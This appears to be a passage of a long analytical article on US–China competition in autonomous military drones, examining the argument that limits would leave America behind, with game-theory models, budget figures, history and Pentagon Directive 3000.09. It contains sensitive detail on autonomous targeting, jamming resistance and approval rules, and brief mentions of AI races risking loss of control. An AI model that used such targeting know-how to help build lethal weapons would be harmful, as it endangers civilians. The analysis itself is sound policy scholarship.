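# US–China military AI competition and the case against restricting autonomous drones

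## Autonomous drones and the argument that limits would leave a country behind

A military drone is an uncrewed aircraft, boat or ground vehicle that armed forces use to watch or attack an enemy. Many armed drones depend on a person who steers them over a radio link. An autonomous drone carries software that does part of that person's work, and the most disputed part is choosing what to attack. The United States and China are both developing such drones and keep most of the details secret.

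Americans who oppose limits on autonomous drones often argue that China will not accept comparable limits, so an America that restrains itself will end up facing a rival with a dangerous lead. An early form of this falling-behind argument appeared in an American military journal in January 2020. A national commission put a version to the president and Congress in 2021, and in 2026 Pentagon officials cited the progress of adversaries as a reason to revise the rules on autonomy. The argument combines several claims, and a person can accept some of them without accepting the others.

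### How a drone finds and strikes a target

Militaries call the steps from finding a target to destroying it the kill chain. For example, when a unit sends a drone against tanks behind a ridge, a commander decides where the drone may go and what it may attack. The drone flies there and scans the ground with a camera or other sensor. A person or a program has to notice an object in the picture, identify it as a tank rather than a tractor, and track it as it moves. In the next step, target selection, a person or a program chooses this particular tank to hit. The drone then fires or dives, and a guidance system steers the weapon over the last stretch.

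Software can do any of these steps after the commander's first decision. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials call Directive 3000.09, a weapon does not count as autonomous as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. Its software can still acquire, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target.

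Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, shows how much a weapon's software can do while the weapon still counts as human-controlled. According to the July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Ukrainian operators picked the final target groups by hand on their screens. Their quadcopters could correct course after losing the radio signal, identify and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact without further help.

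Jamming gives armies a practical reason to give drones more autonomy. It often brings down drones in Ukraine, as Bajak reported in *Competition to field military drone swarms could fuel global arms race* (2024), and a drone that can finish an attack alone doesn't need a link that the enemy can jam. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the technology investor and policy analyst Charles Ferguson (2026) adds speed and numbers as reasons. He argues that only AI-enabled defences could answer 10,000 AI-enabled drones attacking together, and that no human organisation could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day. By his count, Ukraine uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, so the figure of hundreds of thousands is a projection, roughly ten times what he reports from the front.

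### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon itself selects the target. Its current definitions date from January 2023, when it reissued its directive on autonomous weapons. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, the White House ordered an update within 90 days.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American attack drone, worked this way. An operator flew the drone and chose the target, then gave up control for the final dive. The drone could keep pursuing that target even if the data link failed.

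A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon after the six tanks on her screen is therefore using it semi-autonomously, but she is using an autonomous weapon if she sends it to hit any tank of that model in the valley. This distinction quickly becomes hard to apply in the field. Just Security describes a brigade that launches drones at a tank formation its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the original human decision still covers a search for each of them.

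An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The idea predates current AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detected enemy radars by their emissions and destroyed them, is arguably an autonomous weapon. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. It reportedly uses onboard AI to pick and attack targets where radio control is impossible.

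An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator monitors it and can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Anduril, an American defence start-up, has marketed its Altius drones this way, with an "operator on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the Altius finds a possible target and the operator then decides whether to attack or abort. This tighter control makes the drone semi-autonomous when it is used that way.

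So the label depends on both what a weapon can do and how a force uses it, and outsiders may know neither. For example, a 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya, with no data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

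A loitering munition is a drone that flies over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then destroys itself by hitting the target. The term recurs in the debate but does not specify a level of autonomy, since it covers both the semi-autonomous Switchblade and the arguably autonomous Harpy. *Killing Me Softly* (MacDonald and Howell, 2020), a survey of more than 250 types of drone, reports that some loitering munitions weigh as little as 3 kilograms, and that the smaller ones typically launch from a tube and stay up for about 20 minutes.

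A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate, so each one doesn't need its own pilot. Some may scout while others attack. In a 2021 exercise at Fort Campbell, Tennessee, one operator supervised more than 100 cheap air and ground drones, Bajak reported, and in 2023 a soldier at Fort Moore, Georgia, ran 45 drones for two and a half hours after 20 minutes of training. The drones in a swarm can coordinate their flying while a person still picks every target. Picking every target gets harder as the swarm grows, because one person can look closely at only so many targets in a minute.

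### The argument in five premises

People who make the falling-behind argument seldom set out every step. In full it needs five:

1. Limits slow the United States. Without them the American military would have more capable autonomous weapons, or have them sooner.
2. Nothing comparable holds China back, and China is gaining.
3. A lead in autonomy matters in war, enough to change who wins or whether China would risk fighting at all.
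4. China would not match American restraint, or it would promise to and then cheat unseen.
5. Loosening the limits is less dangerous than lagging.

The conclusion fails if any one of these claims is false. If American rules delay the Pentagon only slightly, scrapping them would save little time, however fast China moves. If autonomy matters less in a Pacific war than, say, missile stocks, the United States could tolerate lagging behind in it. The claim about Chinese restraint is meant to rule out a mutual limit. Judging whether China would agree to one requires evidence about its interests, but whether it could cheat is partly a technical question, because a permitted drone and a forbidden one may differ only in their software.

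The last premise is a comparison of risks. Someone could accept the other premises and still reject the argument by arguing that hurried weapons fail, or that each side's defensive preparations alarm the other, a pattern scholars call the security dilemma. Advocates also tend to overlook that if hurried autonomous weapons often fail, a lead that China won by hurrying is worth less too.

### Limits on research, development, fielding and use

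"Restricting" autonomous drones could mean limiting their research, development, fielding or use. A limit on research would stop laboratories from studying, for instance, how software recognises a vehicle from the air. A limit on development would allow that research but stop a programme from turning it into a weapon. The Pentagon defines formal development as starting fairly late, at a decision point called Milestone B for the largest programmes and after a preliminary design review for others. A limit on fielding would allow prototypes, tests and exercises but keep the weapon out of operational use. A limit on use would let units have the weapon but restrict what they do with it, for example by requiring an operator to approve each attack.

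The falling-behind argument is strongest against limits on research, because expertise takes years to build, a rival's laboratory work is hard to observe, and a country that had stopped could not restart quickly. The argument is much weaker against limits on use. According to the accounts above, the Altius already operates with a human decision that its software may not need. A government that wanted to drop that step in wartime would have to change its orders and retrain its crews, which is much easier than inventing the drone. A ban on fielding would be harder to reverse than a limit on use, because factories would not have built up stocks and soldiers would not have practised, though the country would still have the design.

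If Washington could lift a limit quickly, Beijing could too. Promises about use therefore require the least sacrifice from either side but are probably the hardest for the other to trust. The claim that limits slow America is strongest against a research ban, while the claim that China would cheat is strongest against a rule about human approval. A speaker who switches between the two kinds of limit can make the case against either look stronger than it is.

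### Who has made the argument

MacDonald and Howell made an early form of the argument in January 2020 in *PRISM*, a journal of the Pentagon's National Defense University. They warned of "the danger of becoming a technological laggard" and wrote that the states which first combined AI with drones would have "a prodigious military advantage". Their own counts, which did not measure autonomy, were less alarming. Israel accounted for 40% of the loitering munitions they identified, and the United States and China for 12.5% each. Of 16 projects for stealthy or fast combat drones, 37% were American and 31% Chinese. But China exported 225 medium-altitude drones between 2012 and 2018, compared with 51 for the United States.

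The most influential version came a year later from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. Work had spoken of a "moral imperative" to explore AI weapons (The Next Web, 2021). In its final report of March 2021, the commission wrote that it "does not support a global prohibition" of autonomous weapons. It wrote that promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*). It also expected AI to "compress decision time frames" (quoted in the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*), requiring responses that people alone could not make quickly enough.

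That is a case against a treaty. On America's own rules, NSCAI judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe, reliable and lawful weapons, provided that a human commander or operator authorised their use. It found little evidence that competitors had procedures as rigorous. The commission did not conclude that American safeguards are the problem, though later users of its argument might suppose it did.

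On 5 August 2024, Schmidt and Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, published "America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future" in *Foreign Affairs*. In *Milley and Schmidt Consider Wars of the Future*, Bay (2024) welcomed the attention the essay would bring but thought its main theme, the effect of cheap drones and electronics on war, was not new.

The other was by Ferguson, who wrote in *AI complacency is compromising Western defense* that if present trends continued the United States and Western Europe "will fall behind China" in AI-driven warfare. This is close to the slogan, but he blamed complacent militaries, slow contractors and technology firms that sold too freely to China, rather than limits on autonomy. He asked for stricter export controls. Two years later he called a group of proposals that included a treaty banning lethal AI drones "both unwise and unlikely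 to succeed", chiefly because inspectors could not reliably verify software. He discloses investments in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups. His support for tighter export controls conflicts with his financial interest in at least Nvidia, which counts somewhat in his favour.

Company leaders have made parts of the argument. Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian report in *US, China race to build AI weapons* that Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, told an interviewer in February 2026 that Russia, China and the United States were all building AI arms as a deterrent and for "mutually assured destruction". Adam Bry, chief executive of the American drone maker Skydio, told Bajak in April 2024 that "the Chinese have an edge in hardware right now" and that he thought America had one in software. Both men sell drones to the American military, so they gain from a sense of urgency. In the reported remarks,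 neither man calls for looser rules on autonomy.

Officials came closer to making that argument in 2026. Frenkel and colleagues reported that some in the Pentagon had already concluded, after a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, that the American programme for uncrewed combat aircraft was behind China's. In April 2026 the military revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg obtained the text and reported, in an article carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also includes a warning about "serious moral and legal dilemmas", and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

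At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, agreed that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". One of several reasons he gave was "what's possible by the adversary", according to Navy Times's *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). An update can tighten rules as well as relax them. Senator Joni Ernst, who had asked the question, was worried that AI targeting was spreading faster than the policy's drafters had foreseen. Michael also spoke of different levels of risk. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes him at greater length, including his reference to policies "consistent with our values" as well as with the threat.

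On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). By 2 December, the command's organisers had near-term deadlines for setting it up, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). But "process" covers budgets and purchasing as well as any rule about who selects a target, and a complaint about slow purchasing is not evidence that limits on autonomy cause the delay.

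The argument has had critics throughout. In 2021, Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban, said the commission's focus on rivals "only serves to encourage arms races" (*U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, carried by the Lincoln Daily News). William Hartung's *AI Goes to War* (2023) attacked the Pentagon's plan for mass-produced drones on similar grounds. In April 2026, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Common Dreams that the US government was neglecting its power to set international norms (*As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*).

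## What arms-race theory says about holding back

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple way to test the falling-behind argument. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to restrain their autonomous drones or to race. Each of the four possible outcomes gets a score for each country, and higher is better. The scores below are illustrative, and the analysis depends only on how they rank the outcomes and, for some conclusions, how far apart they are.

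### Two games with different advice

The argument is usually imagined as a prisoner's dilemma. The American score comes first in each cell.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States scores higher by racing whatever China does. It scores 5 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

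The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. In an arms race of this kind, the best outcome for each country is that both hold back.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now the right choice depends on what the other side will do. If p is the chance that China restrains, American restraint scores 5p on average and racing scores 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint does at least as well as racing when p is at least one half.

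Chinese intentions matter in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where America does better by racing even if China holds back. Someone who opposes limits because China would not match them is reasoning as if the game were a stag hunt, so good evidence of Chinese restraint would reverse the conclusion. To keep opposing limits despite such evidence, they would have to argue that America should race even if China doesn't, which is harder to defend in public.

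The threshold of one half also depends on how badly a country fares if it alone holds back. Suppose the American limit is a rule about use that Washington could lift within weeks, so that lone restraint scores 1.5 instead of 0. Restraint is then the better choice in the stag hunt once p exceeds one fifth. A ban on research, which is slower to undo, raises the threshold.

Which game the two countries are in depends on the weapons. The more a temporary lead could win, and the longer the rival would need to catch up, the closer the situation comes to a prisoner's dilemma. If a one-sided lead wins little and mutual racing brings accidents or a war that neither wanted, it is closer to a stag hunt. It could also be what game theorists call deadlock, in which a country prefers that both race rather than both hold back, perhaps because it expects to build more drones than its rival. No treaty helps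 with such a country, and the United States and China may be in different positions.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, would be a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma", in which each side does best to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. If the winner could overpower every other military, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, and the winner might lose control of its AI. Little of this applies to drones, because better targeting software is a gradual improvement, and the paper says that rivals can keep pace when improvement is gradual. A drone race is therefore less valuable to win but also less frightening, which weakens both the case for racing and the paper's case for cooperation.

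### How long cheating can go unseen

Real governments choose again every year, and they can punish a country that cheats. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma repeats and cheating goes undetected for k rounds, after which cooperation ends for good and both countries race. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a government values the next round compared with the current one.

Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 in each of the first k rounds and 1 in every round afterwards, for a total of [5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ]/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, which simplifies to:

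δᵏ ≥ 1/2

If a round is a year and δ is 0.9, restraint holds even when cheating stays hidden for six years, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. If δ is 0.8, it holds when cheating stays hidden for three years. The premise that China could cheat unseen is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how long the cheating would stay hidden. A monitoring system that took two years to catch a violation would be enough to sustain restraint in either example.

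Several things make the condition harder to meet. If a lone racer scored 9 instead of 5, δᵏ would have to be at least 3/4, and with δ at 0.9 the safe delay would shrink from six years to two. A government that expects war soon has a low δ, because it doubts there will be many later rounds. If a few years of cheating could win a war, the threat to end cooperation afterwards would not deter cheating. The calculation also assumes no false alarms.

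### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, left calculation out of his model of arms races. His governments mostly react. If x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, then:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The left side is how fast a country's arms grow. k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's arms, a measures how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g represents the grievance or ambition that would lead it to arm without provocation. In Richardson's full version, each country has its own values of k, a and g.

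Suppose arms levels are measured in billions of dollars a year, with k = 1, a = 2 and g = 10. Two countries that start from zero each reach 6.3 after one year and 8.6 after two, then level off at 10. At that level, fear and grievance each push spending up by 10, and cost pushes it down by 20. If k = 2 and a = 1 instead, each country's spending reaches 17 after one year, 64 after two and 191 after three, and it never levels off. When both countries have the same k, a and g, spending levels off if a is larger than k and grows without limit if a is smaller.

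The model also shows what happens when one country holds back alone. In the stable case, if the United States drops its g to zero while China keeps its own at 10, American spending settles at 3.3 and Chinese spending at 6.7. China cuts its spending by a third without promising anything, because it has less to react to. But it now spends twice as much as the United States, when before they spent the same. In the runaway case, the same cut in g delays the growth by about eight months.

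Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Nobody knows the real values of k, the strength of each side's reaction to the other's arms, for American and Chinese drone programmes, and secrecy makes them hard to estimate. A government can also react only to what it sees. If Washington kept buying the same number of drones but required crew approval for each strike, Beijing might see no restraint.

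### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) why two countries that only want to be safe can still arm against each other. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure. Those states respond, and the first state may end up no safer than before.

Jervis argued that two conditions decide how severe the security dilemma becomes. It is worse when attacking is easier than defending, because waiting is then dangerous, and when a rival can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Long-range drones make that distinction difficult. A force that the United States bought to sink an invasion fleet off Taiwan could also strike ports on the Chinese mainland, and a Chinese officer couldn't tell from the drones themselves which they had been ordered to do. Short-range interceptors that only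 shoot down other drones cause less alarm.

Software adds a problem that Jervis did not have to consider. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can disagree about which is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win. The paper is about far more powerful AI than a drone carries, but targeting software is also hard to count.

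Speed can produce the same spiral. Robert Work, while deputy defence secretary, asked what America should do if its competitors let machines decide and the machines proved faster, "even if they're bad". Each side might then automate because the other has done so, although both would prefer slower wars under human control. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) compares this with poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed gas partly because it feared French work on it, and both armies suffered more without either gaining much.

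Scharre fairly reports a good reply to these arguments. The political scientist Charles Glaser observed that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response, and arming is sometimes the better choice even after accounting for that response. Much depends on what China wants. American restraint should calm Beijing if it builds autonomous weapons mainly because it fears American ones, but may hasten an attack if Beijing is waiting for a good moment to take Taiwan by force. Jervis drew this distinction in an earlier book, between conflicts that spiral out of fear and conflicts that a firm threat prevents. A government can have both motives, which is partly why its motives are hard to infer from what it builds.

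### A race in which safety costs speed

The models so far treat all racing as equally dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), teams competing to build the first very powerful AI choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability level and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability *minus* safety wins, so being more careful always slows a team down. The winner's AI then works safely with a probability equal to the safety level that team chose. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone scores 0.

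In a safe victory, the winner scores 1 and the loser scores 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's strength, let Δ be the leader's advantage and e the enmity between the teams. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, or cut its own safety to just under s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. It will accept defeat only if s is no greater than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win. With an advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same advantage and total enmity, the chance is 80%. With an advantage of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can be completely careful.

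This gives some support to people who want America to have a large lead, since a country that is far ahead in the model can take its time. But the lead has to come from greater capability, because a country that gets ahead by dropping its safeguards has given up what the lead was supposed to protect.

The model's oddest result is that teams are less safe when they know more about each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have total enmity, and chance sets each one's capability between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If they know both, the winner's safety averages only one third, because close competitors can see how close they are. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, detecting cheating sooner helps sustain restraint. The results differ because the Armstrong model has a single race and no agreement to enforce.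 An arms-control treaty needs information about whether a rival has kept its promises, which is different from information about how strong the rival is.

The model leaves out a great deal about drones. Neither country can win a drone race for good. A failure harms some soldiers or civilians and possibly starts a wider fight, but it doesn't ruin both countries equally. Safety also often makes a weapon more useful, since a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle has wasted the shot. That should make commanders more careful than the teams in the model, but not necessarily careful enough, because a weapon can work well on most days and still be dangerous in a crisis, and testing for rare failures takes time.

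In an order on military AI, quoted by Lawfare, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. This is the last premise of the falling-behind argument. The model can show what follows from believing it, but not whether it is true of drones.

### Whether this is an arms race at all

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who has written widely on autonomous weapons, argued in 2021 that the phrase "AI arms race" was wrong. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires competition between at least two rivals to cause abnormally fast growth in their military spending. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5% a year after inflation normal, whereas in an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%. Scharre contrasted these rates with a Bloomberg Government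 estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget.

Wallace's definition is about growth, but Scharre's figure is a share, so it doesn't quite fit the test. A small programme can grow very quickly, and in 2026 the Pentagon proposed a large increase for one. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office set up in 2025 to speed up the purchase of cheap drones, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, was up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* notes that this was more than the whole request for the Marine Corps.

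The official breakdown is less dramatic. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), published under the Pentagon's new name, lists $53.6 billion for "Drone Dominance" and calls it a multi-year investment. The remaining billion was probably in the ordinary budget, where House appropriators later gave the group that amount. Of the $53.6 billion:

- $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles
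- $14.4 billion would pay for defences against other people's drones
- $13.5 billion would go to supplying autonomous forces under attack
- $4.5 billion would pay for software and other work that lets autonomous systems operate together
- $4.3 billion would train and support the people who use them

Only the $4.5 billion is plainly for autonomy. The defensive $14.4 billion is also the part that Jervis's reasoning suggests should worry China least. So the share of the budget that counts as "military AI" depends heavily on where one draws the line:

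| What counts | Requested for fiscal 2027 | Share of the $1,450 billion department request |
|---|---|---|
| Software and integration for collaborating systems | $4.5 billion | 0.3% |
| The whole Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion | 3.8% |
| All "next generation technology and autonomy", including $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |

The narrowest budget line puts the share below Scharre's 0.7%, and the widest line in the same budget puts it at ten times that. This illustrates the warning in CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* that cleverly chosen AI statistics can support almost any story.

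The 240-fold rise also needs care, because it compares an office that had barely started with one that would have taken over much of the department's drone buying. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon as a whole requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons in fiscal 2026, and more than $70 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons together in fiscal 2027. That is still more than a fourfold increase in a year. Wallace measured total military spending, and the Office of Management and Budget put the rise in that total at 44%, which is also far outside his normal range. But the total covers everything from barracks to missile defence, and Wallace's definition requires two countries to be racing. China's announced defence budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. That is fast by his standard but below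 the level he called a race, although outside analysts generally think that China spends more than it announces.

The $53.6 billion is also only a request. The administration put it in a $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. The normal route takes 60 votes and would need some Democrats. McDougal (2026) reported in August, in *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*, that none of the bills the defence committees had released dealt with the $350 billion. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $1 billion for the Autonomous Warfare Group.

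Republicans did begin work on a much smaller reconciliation bill. In July the House passed a budget plan with $60 billion for all of defence, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. The Senate put off voting on its version, which had the same figure. In October, Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* describes this as a one-time sum outside the fiscal 2027 request, and it is unclear how much of it overlaps with the $53.6 billion.

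In November, Senate appropriators criticised the administration for relying on reconciliation for another programme, the Golden Dome missile shield (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). In early December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the large reconciliation bill had probably reached a dead end. He still hoped to reach the same total through "different vehicles" (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*).

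If the House figure of $1 billion survives, the group's budget will have grown more than fourfold but will still be about a tenth of one percent of defence spending. Scharre's claim that AI spending is too small for an arms race would then look about right for the money provided, but badly out of date about what the Pentagon wants. The episode also bears directly on the falling-behind argument, because the largest proposed expansion of American drone forces stalled over how the administration chose to pay for it, not because of any rule on autonomy.

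Scharre thought "security dilemma" described the competition better than "arms race", but he still worried that militaries might skip testing if they believed, even mistakenly, that they were in a race.

### The missile gap

The best-known case of Americans wrongly believing they were falling behind began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In August 1958, the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union would have its first operational intercontinental missiles in 1959, and that it could have about 100 within a year of that date and 500 within two or three years. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop forecast 1,000 Soviet missiles in 1961 against 70 American ones. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960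 presidential campaign.

By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in the middle of 1961. The CIA expected about 150. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in response, expected 200, while the Army and Navy expected 50. That same month an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of Soviet territory. As coverage improved, the estimates fell sharply, and in September 1961 the agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Later accounts usually say the Soviets had four operational missiles, fewer than the United States had.

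Analysts had mostly estimated what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow made missiles its priority, but readers took these estimates as forecasts. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting about Soviet missile production. The correction came too late to undo the American buildup, and Kennedy's administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles after it knew that the missile gap didn't exist.

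One false alarm can't show that fears about China are also false. American intelligence has erred in the other direction too. A few weeks after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the CIA estimated that it would most probably get one in 1953. The missile gap does show how easily production capacity, a rival's boasting and the interests of the service that wants the weapon can combine to inflate an estimate. All three are present in the debate about drones. Satellites eventually settled the missile question by counting launchers, but that won't work for software that determines whether a drone needs its operator.

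### What hearing about rivals does to public opinion

Kennedy's campaign suggests that fear of falling behind is good politics, and some experimental evidence supports this for autonomous weapons. In a 2013 poll of 1,000 Americans commissioned by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55% opposed fully autonomous weapons and 26% supported them. Campaigners for a ban have cited results like these as a sign that such weapons offend the public conscience, a standard in the law of war.

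Michael Horowitz (2016), in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*, suspected that public opposition to autonomous weapons was weaker than it appeared, because pollsters had asked about the weapons without any context. He ran two survey experiments in the United States, giving respondents different information before asking their opinion. Respondents were significantly more willing to support developing autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to support using them when this would protect American troops.

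These experiments are now a decade old, and respondents were reacting to a few sentences about weapons that most of them had never considered. People who support developing such weapons may also want strict limits on their use. Still, the result gives American officials and drone makers a reason to talk about Chinese progress whether or not they have measured it well. A mistaken estimate should affect public support in the same way as a correct one, since respondents could not check what they were told.

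## What American rules forbid and permit

A limit can slow the United States only if it forbids something the military wants or makes the military wait for it. People usually have in mind Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The Pentagon may develop and use lethal autonomous weapons, and nobody has to control them by hand. News reports often describe the directive as a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, or as a rule that a person must control every strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in March, corrects both errors.

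The directive sets out a procedure for approving some of these weapons and sets testing standards for all of them. How much this restricts the military depends on which weapons need approval, how early they need it and who can waive it.

### One drone's path through the directive

Suppose an Army laboratory wants a loitering munition that hunts mobile missile launchers. A soldier would send it to a valley, where it would search for up to an hour, recognise a launcher by its shape and heat, and dive on it. It would need no radio link after launch.

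The laboratory can collect pictures of launchers, train the software and fly prototypes over a test range without the directive's special approval. The directive does not ban research, though its general standards apply to design and testing. The laboratory needs the special approval only before formal development, and by then the engineers should have largely matured the technology.

The Army then has to decide whether its drone needs the senior review. That depends on how the Army intends to use the drone, and small differences in intended use can change the answer.

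| Version of the weapon | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| An operator picks each launcher on a screen and the drone homes in on it | No |
| The drone picks launchers itself while an operator watches and can call it off | Yes |
| The drone picks launchers itself, with no link to anyone | Yes |
| The drone can switch between operator-picked and self-picked targets | Yes |
| An interceptor picks out drones attacking a staffed base or crewed ship, and an operator can stop it | No |
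| The same interceptor protects an uncrewed boat on deployment | No |
| A gun at the base picks out attacking soldiers, and an operator can stop it | Yes |
| An unarmed scout finds launchers and reports them | The directive does not apply |

The exemptions for defensive weapons undercut one of the better arguments for loosening the rules, which builds on Ferguson's point about defence against mass drone attacks. A base can already have a weapon that selects and shoots down incoming drones by itself, without senior review, as long as an operator can stop it. The exemption mentions "saturation attacks", which are attempts to overwhelm a defence with numbers. It covers only defence against attacks by objects such as drones and missiles, so the gun in the table needs review. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines at all. The omission of mines is odd, because they have killed people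 for well over a century without anyone selecting the victim.

The launcher hunter does need the review. Before formal development, the Army must get approval from three officials: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest-ranking American officer. A working group that includes lawyers and testers advises them.

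At this stage they are judging a design and a set of plans. They must verify that commanders can exercise judgment over the drone's use, that the design accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and that it minimises failures and tampering. They also need to see a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests. The drone has to finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from its operator. This drone has no link to its operator, so it would have to break off.

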